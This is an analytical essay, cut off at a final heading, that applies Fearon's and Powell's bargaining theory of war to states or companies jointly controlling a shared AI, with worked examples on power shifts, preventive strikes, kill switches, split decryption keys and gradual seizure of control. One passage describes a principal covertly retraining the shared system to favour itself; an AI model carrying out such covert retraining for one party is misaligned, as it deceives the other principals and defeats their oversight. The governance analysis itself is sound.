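# Shifting power and the commitment problem in bargains over a shared AI's objectives

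## How principals bargain over a shared AI, and why bargains fail

A shared AI is an AI system that several parties build or run under an agreement on what it should pursue. Its principals are the parties whose aims it should serve, such as states, companies, factions or individuals. Each principal has a weight, which is the share its aims have in the system's objective. The agreement can collapse even though every principal would do better by keeping it. For example, the AI may strengthen some principals more than others. Those who gain can later demand new terms, and those who lose ground may foresee this and leave or attack while they still can.

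Political scientists who study war call the difficulty a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Their theory is about states and territory, and very little published work applies it to an AI's objectives. The example of two principals, R and D, applies the theory in this way, but the theorists did not discuss this case themselves.

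Two parties, R and D, jointly fund one AI. Their agreement sets how much weight the AI's objective gives to each party's aims, what access each party has to the system, and who may change these terms later. A party's disagreement point is what it can expect if the agreement breaks down. Both parties expect a power shift, which is a change in their disagreement points over time. R, the rising party, expects its disagreement point to improve, while D, the declining party, expects its own to worsen.

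### Plans for jointly run AI

Governments have begun to pool money and computing power for AI on a modest scale. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a French presidential press release of 2 December, announced a non-profit research lab jointly initiated by seven European countries and the European Commission. The first round is worth more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on the specialised chips that train AI. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027 as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains the underlying reason, which is that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone.

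Plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all economically useful human work, go much further. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that one consortium of states be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, is more concrete, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Under this proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other founding members 15% between them. Ordinary business would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide it alone. Changes to the AI's basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block a change but not force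 one through. Even with the support of every other founder, it would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers a private company that foreign governments and citizens may buy into. Each share would carry the same claim on profits, but its class would determine whether it had, for example, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Both plans divide votes without writing numerical weights for members into the AI's objective. Votes and weights are still closely related, because whoever can amend the objective can change the weights.

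### What power means between principals

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Powell treated power as the amount that each side can lock in for itself by some costly means, such as a war, a coup, or a law that shields a policy from the next government. This broad definition suits AI, since many disputes between principals would never lead to armed conflict.

If the agreement between R and D collapsed, what each was left with would depend on whose territory the data centres were on, who employed the engineers, who could pay for the next training run, who held a working copy of the model, and whose courts had final authority. Legal control matters a great deal. In Bostrom's plan, the host government can forbid the company to develop or sell a product, whatever the shareholders want. If the United States broke its word, foreign partners could respond more crudely,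 by seizing the data centres on their own territory.

According to Forethought, if the United States went ahead alone, other countries could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets, build a rival AI, or, at the extreme, attack data centres. The note concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was near. Physical force also constrains companies differently from states. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that a government can take over a company that is becoming too powerful, whereas only threats from other countries could check a government-led project.

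The AI itself is a further source of power, through the help it gives each principal. Equal access need not mean equal help. If R has more laboratories and factories in which to use the system's work, R will pull ahead even while both sides keep every term of the agreement. (Control over the AI can also bring more control later, which makes bargaining over it harder still.)

### The bargaining range

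If both sides know beforehand that a fight will waste part of what they are fighting over, some division of the whole must leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why they do not agree on such a division.

Suppose the whole stake is worth 1, the winner of a conflict takes all of it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If D would win with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4, D can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from conflict and R can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is wasted. D should accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and R should accept any that gives D less than 0.7, because R then keeps more than 0.3. Both sides therefore do better than in conflict if D's share is between 0.5 and 0.7, an interval called the bargaining range.

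In general, if D would win a conflict with probability p and the two sides' costs of conflict are c_D and c_R, the range runs from p − c_D to p + c_R. A change in relative strength moves the range. Its width is the sum of the two costs (unless it runs into 0 or 1), so imbalance alone does not close it. In the lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, p can also stand for the share of the stake that D would hold after the conflict, and the arithmetic is the same. That reading often fits an AI project better, since a breakup could leave each principal with some of the chips and staff.

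Fearon used this result to argue against a common explanation of war, that states fight when they expect to gain by it. If an old agreement gives D only 0.3, D would gain by fighting, since it can expect 0.5 from a fight. But R, knowing this, should raise D's share to slightly over 0.5 and keep nearly 0.5, because a fight would leave R with 0.3. D's expected gain therefore explains why the two would make a new deal, but not why they would fight.

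The argument rests on three fairly weak assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of winning, even if their estimates differ. Neither side may prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value. The stake must also divide finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. This last assumption needs care when the stake is an AI. Suppose the AI maximises the weighted sum of both principals' payoffs, with a weight of 0.6 on D's and 0.4 on R's. If each principal values resources in proportion to their amount, the AI will give everything to D, because each unit adds 0.6 to the sum if D receives it and only 0.4 if R does. A share of 0.6 in the calculation therefore has to mean 0.6 of what the AI produces. An agreement could fix that share directly, for instance by dividing the system's working time.

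### Why bargains fail all the same

Fearon allowed three answers to the puzzle that do not assume anyone is irrational. One is that the parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose D believes, as before, that it would win with probability 0.6, and R believes that R would win with probability 0.7. D will accept no less than 0.5 and R no less than 0.6, so no division of 1 satisfies both. Rational parties with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so each must know something the other does not. They could share what they know, but each gets a better deal by looking stronger than it is, and each knows this about the other. In Fearon's example, the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even. Japan could not correct the Russians by saying that its army was good, because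 they had no reason to believe it, and revealing its war plans would have ruined the plans.

R and D can also fail to reach a bargain when they agree on the odds of winning, if R does not know how much a conflict would cost D. Suppose the cost is either 0.1, in which case D refuses anything below 0.5, or 0.3, in which case D will settle for 0.3. If R offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If R offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when D accepts and can expect only 0.3 when D fights. Once R thinks the high cost is more likely than the low one, the lower offer gives it more on average, so R knowingly risks conflict. D cannot remove R's uncertainty by stating its cost, because it would claim a low cost in either case. A costly act, such as training a rival model, is more convincing, though in Fearon's account costly signals often work because they carry some danger of war.

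Powell does not think that ignorance alone can explain why bargains fail. In the usual informational models, a side that learned exactly what its opponent required would always concede it, since fighting would leave it worse off. Powell finds this a strange reading of 1939, when Britain became more confident about what kind of adversary Hitler was and less willing to satisfy him. Long civil wars raise a similar doubt, because the fighters usually know each other's strength quite well after a few years.

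Commitment problems can arise even when R and D know each other's strength, costs and intentions exactly. R will keep its promise to respect D's weight only as long as it has reason to. Once R is stronger, it can ask for more, and D will have to give way or fight on worse terms. This can happen even if R is neither greedy nor insincere. Fearon traces the lack of trust to the situation, which gives one side a reason to go back on its word. If the expected power shift is large and fast enough compared with the costs of conflict, nothing R can credibly offer today will satisfy D. The result also depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period relative to this one. When δ is near 0, D hardly cares what R will do later.

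Fearon links the commitment problem to anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements. Courts can enforce a deal between two companies in one country, but two governments would need a third-party guarantee, which is an outsider's promise to protect the weaker side or to punish whoever breaks the deal. How severe the problem is for a shared AI therefore depends on who the principals are and on whether the AI could make one of them too strong for the courts to restrain.

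The remaining explanation is an indivisible stake. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and perhaps only one principal can hold the final authority to rewrite an AI's objective. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it matters much in practice, since the parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell objects that a bargaining range exists even when the stake cannot be split. If R and D fight over such an authority, with the odds and costs as before, they can expect 0.3 and 0.5. If they draw lots for it at the same odds, they can expect 0.4 and 0.6, so both prefer the lottery. But neither can be sure that the loser will accept the result, just as arbitration saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. On this view indivisibility is itself a commitment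 problem, which leaves two explanations, although introductory courses such as MIT's still teach three. Powell has the stronger argument, and it implies that a way to hold the loser to the outcome will help principals who share an AI more than finer ways of dividing authority.

### Preventive action, preemptive action and defection

In preventive action, a side sacrifices something now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. D might sabotage the training run that would put R ahead, or seize the data centre on its own territory. D could have reason to do this even if it never expected R to attack. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but controlling much more oil would have given Iraq considerable leverage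 over the United States.

Preemptive action is a strike that one side makes because it thinks the other is about to strike. It requires an advantage in moving first, but no long-term shift in power. Fearon compares two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose D would prevail with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if R did, with costs still at 0.1 each. D will refrain from striking only if its share is at least 0.65, and R will refrain only if D's share is at most 0.55. No share meets both conditions, and this happens whenever the advantage of going first (0.3 here) exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Fearon thought such an extreme case rare between states, and expected first-strike advantages mostly to narrow the range of acceptable shares and so make other bargaining problems worse. AI could make the extreme case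 less rare if one successful strike brought a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The prospect of future dealings would then restrain neither side, because the winner would no longer have to bargain with the loser.

Defection means leaving or breaking the agreement without attacking. D could withdraw its engineers and build a rival AI, and R could quietly retrain the shared system to favour its own aims. Forethought worries mainly that the strongest member, the United States, might defect by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. It proposes encrypting the trained model and splitting it among the founding members, so that two-thirds of them must agree before anyone can decrypt it. It also proposes giving the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. However,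 a founder that expected its power to decline might try to use those switches for preventive action, before the United States had broken any promise.

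## When an expected power shift rules out every peaceful deal

A founder that holds a kill switch and expects to lose power must choose between using the switch now and bargaining later from a weaker position. Fearon and Powell worked out how much power a party must expect to lose before it rejects every peaceful offer. Their algebra is short, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what its terms represent when the parties are bargaining over a shared AI.

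### How large a shift is too large

Suppose the AI produces a value of 1 each year, which R and D divide. Either can start a conflict in any year, and the winner takes everything the AI produces from then on. D would win a conflict this year with probability p, but from next year on with probability only p − Δ, so Δ measures the power shift. A conflict also causes a one-time loss of c_D to D and c_R to R. Both sides know these numbers. They can divide this year's output however they like, but neither can commit to a division of next year's.

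A party with discount factor δ values an output of 1 every year for ever at 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If D fights now, it can therefore expect

p/(1 − δ) − c_D.

If D keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is 1, since there is no more to hand over. Next year R could fight and expect (1 − p + Δ)/(1 − δ) − c_R, so R will not settle for less than that. The remainder, (p − Δ)/(1 − δ) + c_R, is the most that D can get from next year on. Seen from today, peace is worth at most

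1 + δ[(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) + c_R].

Comparing the two expressions, D does better to fight, whatever R offers, when

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c_D + δc_R.

The left side is the present value of everything D loses through the shift. On the right side, 1 − p is the most R can add to D's share this year, raising it from p to the whole, and the other two terms are the costs that peace avoids. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) derived the same condition for a rising and a declining state, treating the cost of fighting as a yearly loss.

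If δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and the cost to each side is 0.5, or half a year's output, the left-hand side is 9Δ and the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.35. So a one-year fall of more than 0.15 in D's chance of winning rules out every peaceful division.

Suppose the fall is 0.2 and the AI's whole future output is worth 10. Fighting now gives D 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and R 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so conflict wastes 1, and both sides would gain from a lasting peace that gave D slightly more than 5.5. Even if R hands over all of this year's output, D still needs a future worth 5 next year (0.9 × 5 = 4.5 today), which means half of the output every year. But next year R can expect 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 from a conflict, so it will leave D no more than 4.5. That is 0.45 of the output a year, 0.05 less than D needs, so the deal fails.

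A smaller fall does not guarantee peace, because the calculation assumes that D will later get the best deal R could accept. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell lets the rising side make take-it-or-leave-it offers in every period, so the declining side later gets only what it could win by fighting. Under that rule, D would fight over any fall above 0.05. If the fall is between 0.05 and 0.15, peace depends on how well D expects to bargain once it is weaker, so D has reason to care about who will draft future amendments.

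### What moves the threshold

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Fall in D's chances above which no peaceful division works |
|---|---|
| None (δ = 0.9, p = 0.6, costs 0.5 each) | 0.15 |
| Less patient parties (δ = 0.8) | 0.33 |
| More patient parties (δ = 0.95) | 0.07 |
| D weaker today (p = 0.3) | 0.18 |
| D stronger today (p = 0.8) | 0.13 |
| Cheap conflict (costs 0.1 each) | 0.07 |
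| Expensive conflict (costs 1 each) | 0.26 |

When power is shifting, patience makes a peaceful deal harder to reach. A patient D gives more weight to its loss, which lasts forever, while R can hand over a whole year's output only once before the shift. In a game that repeats without change, patience instead helps the players cooperate, because each cares about the punishment that would follow a breach. Powell shows that the condition for breakdown can never hold in such a game, because power does not shift.

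Part of this effect arises because the example treats the damage from conflict as a single loss of 0.5, which is trivial to a party that values the future at 100. At δ = 0.99, a fall of under 0.02 is therefore enough for conflict. Powell prefers to assume that fighting destroys a fixed fraction d of all future output. Very patient parties then fight only if Δ(1 − d) > d. If conflict destroys a tenth of everything, the fall must exceed 0.11; if it destroys a third, the fall must exceed 0.5. For a shared AI, it therefore matters a good deal whether a breakup would require a year of rebuilding or permanently scatter the people who know how to run the system.

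The more a conflict would hurt R next year, the less R can extract then and the more it can credibly leave to D, which helps to keep the peace. D's present strength makes peace harder to keep, because a party that could already win most of the stake by fighting has little to gain from even the largest offer R could make this year.

### The general condition

War is only one case. Let M_D(t) and M_R(t) be what each side can secure for itself from period t on, whatever the other does, and let B be the value of everything there is to divide from then on. Powell proved that bargaining must break down if

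δM_R(t+1) − M_R(t) > B − [M_D(t) + M_R(t)].

In words, what R can secure grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example with a fall of 0.2, R can secure 3.5 this year and 5.5 next year, which is worth 4.95 today. R therefore gains 1.45, while peace saves only 10 − 9 = 1. Put differently, D can secure 5.5 now and R can secure 4.95 from next year on, so their claims add up to 10.45, but only 10 is available.

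Powell found this condition behind several models that other political scientists had built for different purposes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, a poor majority governs, and a rich elite can overthrow it without losing much only during an economic slump. The poor would like to prevent a coup by lowering taxes, but they cannot set taxes below zero, so they would have to keep taxes low for years to satisfy the rich. The economy will probably recover before then, ending the threat of a coup, and the poor will then raise taxes. The rich foresee this and launch the coup during the slump. When the rich govern, a slump gives the poor a chance to revolt, and the rich hand over power to avoid a revolution. Under some conditions, the country alternates between democracy and dictatorship.

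In Fearon's model of secession, the government is usually strong but occasionally weak. When weak, it can offer rebels complete control of their region, but it cannot commit to leaving them in control once it recovers, so they fight while it is still weak. In de Figueiredo's model of party politics, a party that seldom wins office adds procedures that make its policy hard to repeal, even though it would rather keep the policy flexible. It cannot deter repeal by threatening to retaliate, because it will rarely be in office to do so.

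The party model has the best statistical support. In American states, de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives who were unlikely to stay in power were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget. With Vanden Bergh, he found that Democrats were more likely to pass laws imposing procedures on state agencies when they expected to lose control. Powell cautions that this evidence comes from strong institutions, where a few seats can turn a minority into a majority. Where institutions are weak, it is much less clear what would cause a sudden shift in power. A consortium with fixed voting thresholds could resemble a legislature in this respect, because one member's departure might give another member a blocking vote.

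Power shifts can also stop a project from growing. In another of Powell's models, whoever holds power divides the output and decides whether to invest. Suppose D controls an AI that produces 1 this year and 1 next year. An upgrade would cost 0.1 this year and raise next year's output to 1.5, but it would cut D's chance of still being in control next year from 0.6 to 0.35. If the controller takes all the output, D expects 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 without the upgrade and 0.9 + 0.35 × 1.5 = 1.425 with it. D therefore refuses, although the upgrade would raise total output, net of its cost, from 2 to 2.4. If the upgrade left D's chance of keeping control at 0.6, D would expect 1.8 and go ahead. A principal that expects to lose power may therefore block improvements long before it considers leaving or attacking.

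### First strikes as power shifts

Preventive action and preemptive action have different motives, but Powell argues that the same mechanism produces both. A side that could strike first but keeps negotiating gives the first-strike advantage to its opponent. The opponent can then secure more than it could a moment earlier, even though nobody has built a new data centre or trained a better model.

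The earlier first-strike example meets the general condition. D's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if R does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If D strikes, it can expect 0.65 and R can expect 0.15, so peace would save 0.2. If D holds back, R can strike and expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. D's restraint therefore raises R's expected payoff by 0.3, more than the 0.2 that peace saves.

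The discount factor hardly matters here, because the shift takes place within one round of talks. Long-term growth may be too slow to meet the condition, but the chance to disable a rival's system in one surprise attack could meet it overnight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states racing towards artificial superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets there. The states in such a race could have both motives at once, since each may fear a rival's eventual lead as well as a surprise attack to prevent its own lead.

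### What the terms mean for a shared AI

For a shared AI, the value of 1 is best read as a year of the system's useful work, and p as the share of the chips, staff and model copies that D would keep after a breakup. The costs include interrupted training, lawsuits, closed markets and months without the system. A period lasts as long as it takes to renegotiate, so the same pace of technical progress produces a larger Δ for principals who meet yearly than for those who meet monthly. The discount factor should be lower if the AI will soon be obsolete, unless whoever controls it will also control its successor.

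It is harder to say when rewritten weights amount to a lost conflict. In the model, the loser gets nothing forever and never bargains again. If R grows stronger and negotiates D's share down from 0.6 to 0.45, D has not lost a conflict, and the smaller share is part of the peaceful future that D compares with fighting now. If R secretly retrains the system so that D gets 0.2, R has used power in Powell's sense, and M_R should reflect the 0.8 that R secures, minus whatever R loses through the retraining and D's response. A rewrite amounts to total defeat only if it leaves D with almost nothing and no means of recovery, for instance because R holds the only working copy and no longer needs D's money, chips or consent.

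The size of an amendment is a poor guide to how much D would lose. Under the weighted-sum objective described earlier, lowering D's weight from 0.51 to 0.49 takes D from everything to nothing. D could reasonably treat that as equivalent to losing a war, while a much larger cut in guaranteed working time might leave it with plenty to bargain over. Fixed shares of output prevent this sudden loss, but R can still demand a new agreement.

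### Testing the assumptions

**Two unitary parties.** States and companies contain factions, and Powell shows that a faction may want a fight that its side as a whole does not. Suppose D would win a conflict with probability 0.6 and the conflict would destroy a tenth of the stake. D as a whole should accept any share above 0.54, and R will concede up to 0.64. D's leaders keep 80% of whatever D gets while they are in office and 20% if their domestic rivals replace them. They expect to stay in office with probability 0.5 if they settle and 0.8 if they fight and win. They will therefore reject any share below about 0.73, which is more than R will concede. They refuse because their own prospects would shift, even though the balance between R and D has not changed. The head of a national AI programme who would lose the post after a merger could face the same choice.

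A third party can matter even more. Powell points out that if one of three actors changes sides, the balance between the other two can suddenly change a lot. In a random sample of 30 of the 139 civil wars that had begun since 1945, Fearon and Laitin found that wars tended to end when foreign support for one side changed. A country that supplies most of a consortium's chips could have as much influence on R and D.

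**A known shift.** The algebra treats the shift Δ as certain, but the general condition also covers an uncertain shift if Δ is replaced by its expected value. If the parties care only about averages, a 50% chance of a fall of 0.4 is as dangerous as a certain fall of 0.2. Both parties must agree on those odds, though, which is hard when they are forecasting the effects of a new AI system.

D fights in the example because victory secures the whole stake for ever. Much of what a declining principal could do to an AI project would only delay its rival. If sabotage set R back by one year, it would save D 0.2 of next year's output, worth 0.18 today. D would not give up 0.5 for that. If sabotage required giving up only 0.1, D would gain 0.08, and R could easily offer more than that from this year's output. Actions that only delay a rival are therefore much easier to prevent with a deal than actions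 that eliminate it.

The basic model also assumes that deterring an opponent costs nothing. Powell treats this cost as a separate cause of war, one that requires no power shift. If two patient sides together spend 12% of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would destroy 10%, at least one of them does better by going to war to try to end the rivalry. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that bearing the cost indefinitely might lead to war or dictatorship. Principals who each maintain a duplicate AI in case the other cheats would bear a similar cost.

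Two further doubts concern the theory's fit with history. Powell himself suspects that the condition requires implausibly large shifts in power. Economic growth alone seems too slow, and a side that foresees the danger can move resources from consumption into arms. The theory also implies that a rising side should keep the peace while it grows stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War, yet went to war anyway. The first doubt may matter less for AI if one training run can shift power as much as decades of industrial growth did for states. The second remains serious, so R's partners cannot assume that R will wait.

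### How such conflicts end

If a commitment problem starts a war, the two sides should be unable to make peace until something removes the problem. Total victory would remove it, but of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, consider this a gap in the theory. If the sides could settle while the problem remained, it is hard to see how it caused the war.

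Their answer is that fighting destroys what the sides are fighting over. In their model, war is a series of battles, and the sides can negotiate before each one. A side that attacks while the other is holding back gains a temporary advantage, so each is tempted to break any truce. As the war consumes resources, a successful surprise attack wins less and less. Eventually the threat of a few more battles deters such an attack, and the truce holds.

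In their worked example, each side starts with resources of 30 and the prize is worth 12. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle carries an 18% chance that one of them collapses. If neither collapses, they settle after 12 battles. By then the total has fallen from 72 to 48, so the war has consumed twice the value of the prize. Each side ends up with 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start. They could have made peace after five battles if each had believed the other's threat to fight to the end. But both know that they will settle after the twelfth battle if they get that far, so neither believes the threat and the war continues.

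This resolves the logical problem, but it does not explain why negotiated endings are so common. In the example, the chance that both sides survive 12 battles is 0.82^12, or about 9%, so the war would usually end in one side's collapse. Leventoğlu and Slantchev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to history. By their argument, R and D might negotiate over a shared AI again after a damaging breakup had left both with less to gain from further attacks. That requires a conflict with many rounds, so it could not happen if the first strike gave one side a decisive strategic advantage.

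### Borrowing to pay in advance

R's difficulty is partly timing. It will be rich next year, but its promise to pay then is worthless, and it cannot pay enough today. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, describe a state in this position as illiquid but not insolvent. If an outside lender advances money against R's future gains, R can compensate D before the power shift.

In the running example, with a fall of 0.2, the best peace R can offer is worth 5.05 to D, and D wants 5.5. R could borrow the missing 0.45 at 15% interest, give it to D along with all of this year's output, and repay about 0.52 next year. R's prospects would then be worth about 4.5 today, compared with 3.5 from a conflict. The sums available to a rising state can be very large. Krainin and colleagues put its future claim at about nine times what it can hand over today, assuming a discount factor of 0.95,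 a war that costs half a year's resources, and even odds after the shift.

Loans do not prevent every war in their model, because interest may be so high that R prefers to fight. R may also need to borrow more than it could repay if the expected shift never came, in which case lenders must allow for default. A small chance of an enormous shift is therefore more dangerous than a near-certain moderate shift of the same expected size. Krainin and colleagues contrast a nuclear weapons programme with a purchase of conventional arms, and a risky attempt at a breakthrough in AI looks more like the nuclear programme. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) also reports evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, that higher interest on government debt made war more likely.

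A loan eases the commitment problem if R spends it on compensating D, but may deepen the problem if R spends it on a larger training run of its own. *Borrowed Power* (Slantchev 2012) examines states that borrow to arm themselves. Because a state is more likely to default if it loses a war, it expects to repay more of its debt if it stays at peace, and it can run up debts that it cannot sustain without fighting.

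The lender also has to come from outside the dispute. D cannot usefully lend to R, because R could refuse to repay as easily as it could refuse to share the AI's output. Loans among states that might one day fight each other have the same weakness, and Krainin and colleagues prove that some power shifts will still lead to war among them. They assume that R repays outsiders whenever it can, because it would lose access to credit if it defaulted. That is plausible for an ordinary state or for a company that answers to a court, but much less so if the AI will make R so powerful that it never needs to borrow again. The lender would then be trusting the same kind of promise that D has already refused to accept.

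## Bargaining over control that brings more power later

In the examples so far, R grew stronger whatever the two principals agreed, but often the agreement itself shifts power. A principal that gains more control over a shared AI, such as extra votes on amendments, more engineers with access or another data centre on its territory, can use that control to demand more in the next round of talks. Its partner may therefore refuse even a modest request for fear of the requests that will follow.

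*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem for two states dividing territory. Land is valuable in itself and also supports an army, so today's border affects each state's chance of winning a future war. Fearon expected similar problems between firms dividing a market under the threat of a price war, and between parties negotiating an electoral system. The paper does not discuss AI, but its mathematics carries over if control of a shared system replaces land.

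### Taking control in slices

The two principals are labeled A and B because neither is bound to gain power in this model. A holds a share x of control over the AI and receives the same share of its output, which is worth 1 per period. B holds the rest. In each period, A announces a new division, and B either accepts it or starts a conflict on the same terms as before, at a one-time cost of c to each side. A's chance of winning, p(x), depends on the division in the previous period because A needs time to turn new control into power.

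In the simplest case, p(x) = x, a principal with half the control has an even chance of winning. Suppose δ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and control starts out equally split. If B fights, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If A demands nothing new, B can wait and fight next period at the same odds, which postpones the loss c and so saves 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05. If A instead takes a slice of size s, B loses s in every period from then on, a discounted total of 10s, so B will tolerate a slice of up to 0.005 and fight over anything larger. In general, the largest slice B will tolerate is c(1 − δ)². B faces the same choice in the next period with slightly less control and gives way again, so A controls everything after 100 periods.

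B foresees all of this and still does not fight, because the slow decline of its control to nothing is worth 4.5 to B, exactly what it could get by fighting. Keeping half the control for ever would be worth 5. The difference is small because most of the decline lies far in the future. A ends up with 5.5, so it gets all of the two sides' joint gain from avoiding a conflict.

Fearon proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which each side's plan is its best reply at every stage. He also proved that this equilibrium is peaceful if p(x) is continuous, so that a tiny change in control never changes the odds abruptly, and if his earlier assumptions about gambles and a finely divisible stake hold. A can then always find a demand small enough that B would rather accept it than fight, and A prefers making that demand to suffering the losses of a conflict.

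Fear of later demands makes B resist smaller demands. If control had no effect on the odds, A could take c(1 − δ) = 0.05 at once and nothing more. When control brings power, A can take only a tenth of that at a time, but it can continue until B has nothing left.

No AI project is likely to keep its present form through a century of yearly talks. Monthly talks would hardly change the pace (A would still need about 91 years), because B saves less by postponing a conflict for a month than for a year. Impatience and the cost of conflict affect the pace far more. With δ = 0.6 and a conflict that costs one year's output, the slice is 0.16, and B loses everything within four years.

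### How much power control adds

Control might add more or less power than this. Fearon lets the odds follow a straight line with slope b through the midpoint, p(x) = 1/2 + b(x − 1/2), and cuts the line off at 0 and 1. Each case in the table starts from an equal split and keeps δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5.

| Slope b | A's first slice | A's share after 10 periods | After 30 periods | Where the division ends |
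|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (control adds little power) | 0.009 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Settles at 0.6 |
| 1 (the simple case above) | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.65 | A has everything in period 100 |
| 2 (control adds much power) | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.68 | A has everything in period 36 |

When the slope is 0.5, A's share settles at 1/2 + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b) = 0.6. B would then win a conflict with probability 0.45 and can expect 4 from it, the same as it would get from keeping its 40% of control permanently, so it will give up no more. The division also moves to 0.6 from any other starting point. If A began with 0.9, B would still have a 30% chance of winning and could expect 2.5 from a conflict but only 1 from keeping its 10% share, so A would have to hand back some control to avoid a conflict.

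When the slope is 2, the balance lies at 0.45 and is unstable, because B's chance of winning falls twice as fast as its share. If A begins above 0.45, it gains until B has nothing. If A begins at 0.4, it would win only 30% of the time and must make concessions that weaken it further. Its share falls to 0.05 within 30 periods. B leaves A that much because B would lose as much by fighting for it as it would gain.

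B can learn very little from the early demands about which of these futures it faces. In the table, the first slice is smallest where control adds the most power, because B is then most reluctant to yield, and A's gains are also slowest there for the first ten periods. A principal that judged its partner's ambitions by the size of the partner's first requests would therefore be least worried in the most dangerous case.

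A's share grows from an equal split partly because A makes all the offers. Fearon showed that the broad pattern holds under other rules, provided either side can always choose to fight. With a slope of 0.5, any peaceful path that always moves in one direction leads to a share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. With a slope of 2, neither side would rather fight than permanently accept a division between 0.45 and 0.55, but whether such a division lasts depends on the rules. Fearon conjectured that it would last if every change needed both sides' consent. This is an argument for giving each principal of a shared AI a veto over amendments while their shares are still nearly equal. A veto adopted later would offer little protection, because by then the stronger side would prefer conflict to the existing terms.

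### Jumps and lumps

Peace can fail if p(x) jumps. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them. Whoever crosses the river can quickly conquer the other side, so A's chance of winning is 0 if it holds less than half the land and 1 if it holds more. Suppose that with exactly half the land A would win with probability 0.6, perhaps because it uses its resources better. A would then expect 5.5 from fighting, more than the 5 it gets from keeping half for ever, and B would expect 3.5. Both would prefer a permanent division that gave A 0.6 of the land to fighting. But even a tiny concession puts A across the river and leaves B defenceless in the next period. B would receive less than 0.5 in all, so it fights.

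An agreement on a shared AI can contain a threshold at which a small gain in control brings a large gain in power. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, decrypting the model would require two-thirds of the founding members. A bloc one member short of that number can only obstruct the others, but with one more it could decrypt the model, copy it and leave. The remaining members might sensibly let the bloc gain several keys, then fight to keep it from gaining the last one it needs.

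A jump causes conflict only if one side also has more power than its present share reflects. If A's chance of winning at the river were 0.5, it could expect only 4.5 from fighting and would be content with its half.

Peace can also fail when control can be transferred only in large units. Suppose the AI runs in five equal data centres, A holds three of them, and the slope is 2. A would win a conflict with probability 0.7, so A can expect 6.5 from fighting and B can expect 2.5. A would get only 6 from keeping three centres permanently. If B hands over a fourth centre, A becomes certain to win a conflict and will take the fifth centre next, so B would rather fight than accept the 0.2 in total that it would get. If A could take a smaller share, it would demand only 0.008 of total control, and B would agree. The principals could make such small transfers possible by sharing one data centre by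 the hour.

But lumps sometimes protect the weaker side. In the simple case with slope 1, suppose control moves only in tenths. A's smallest demand would take 0.1 from B in every period, or 1 in total, and B would rather lose 0.5 in a conflict. A also gains nothing from fighting, so the division stays where it is. Fearon found that with lumps and patient players, rough equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful, while moderate imbalances lead to conflict.

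### Bargaining over the sources of power

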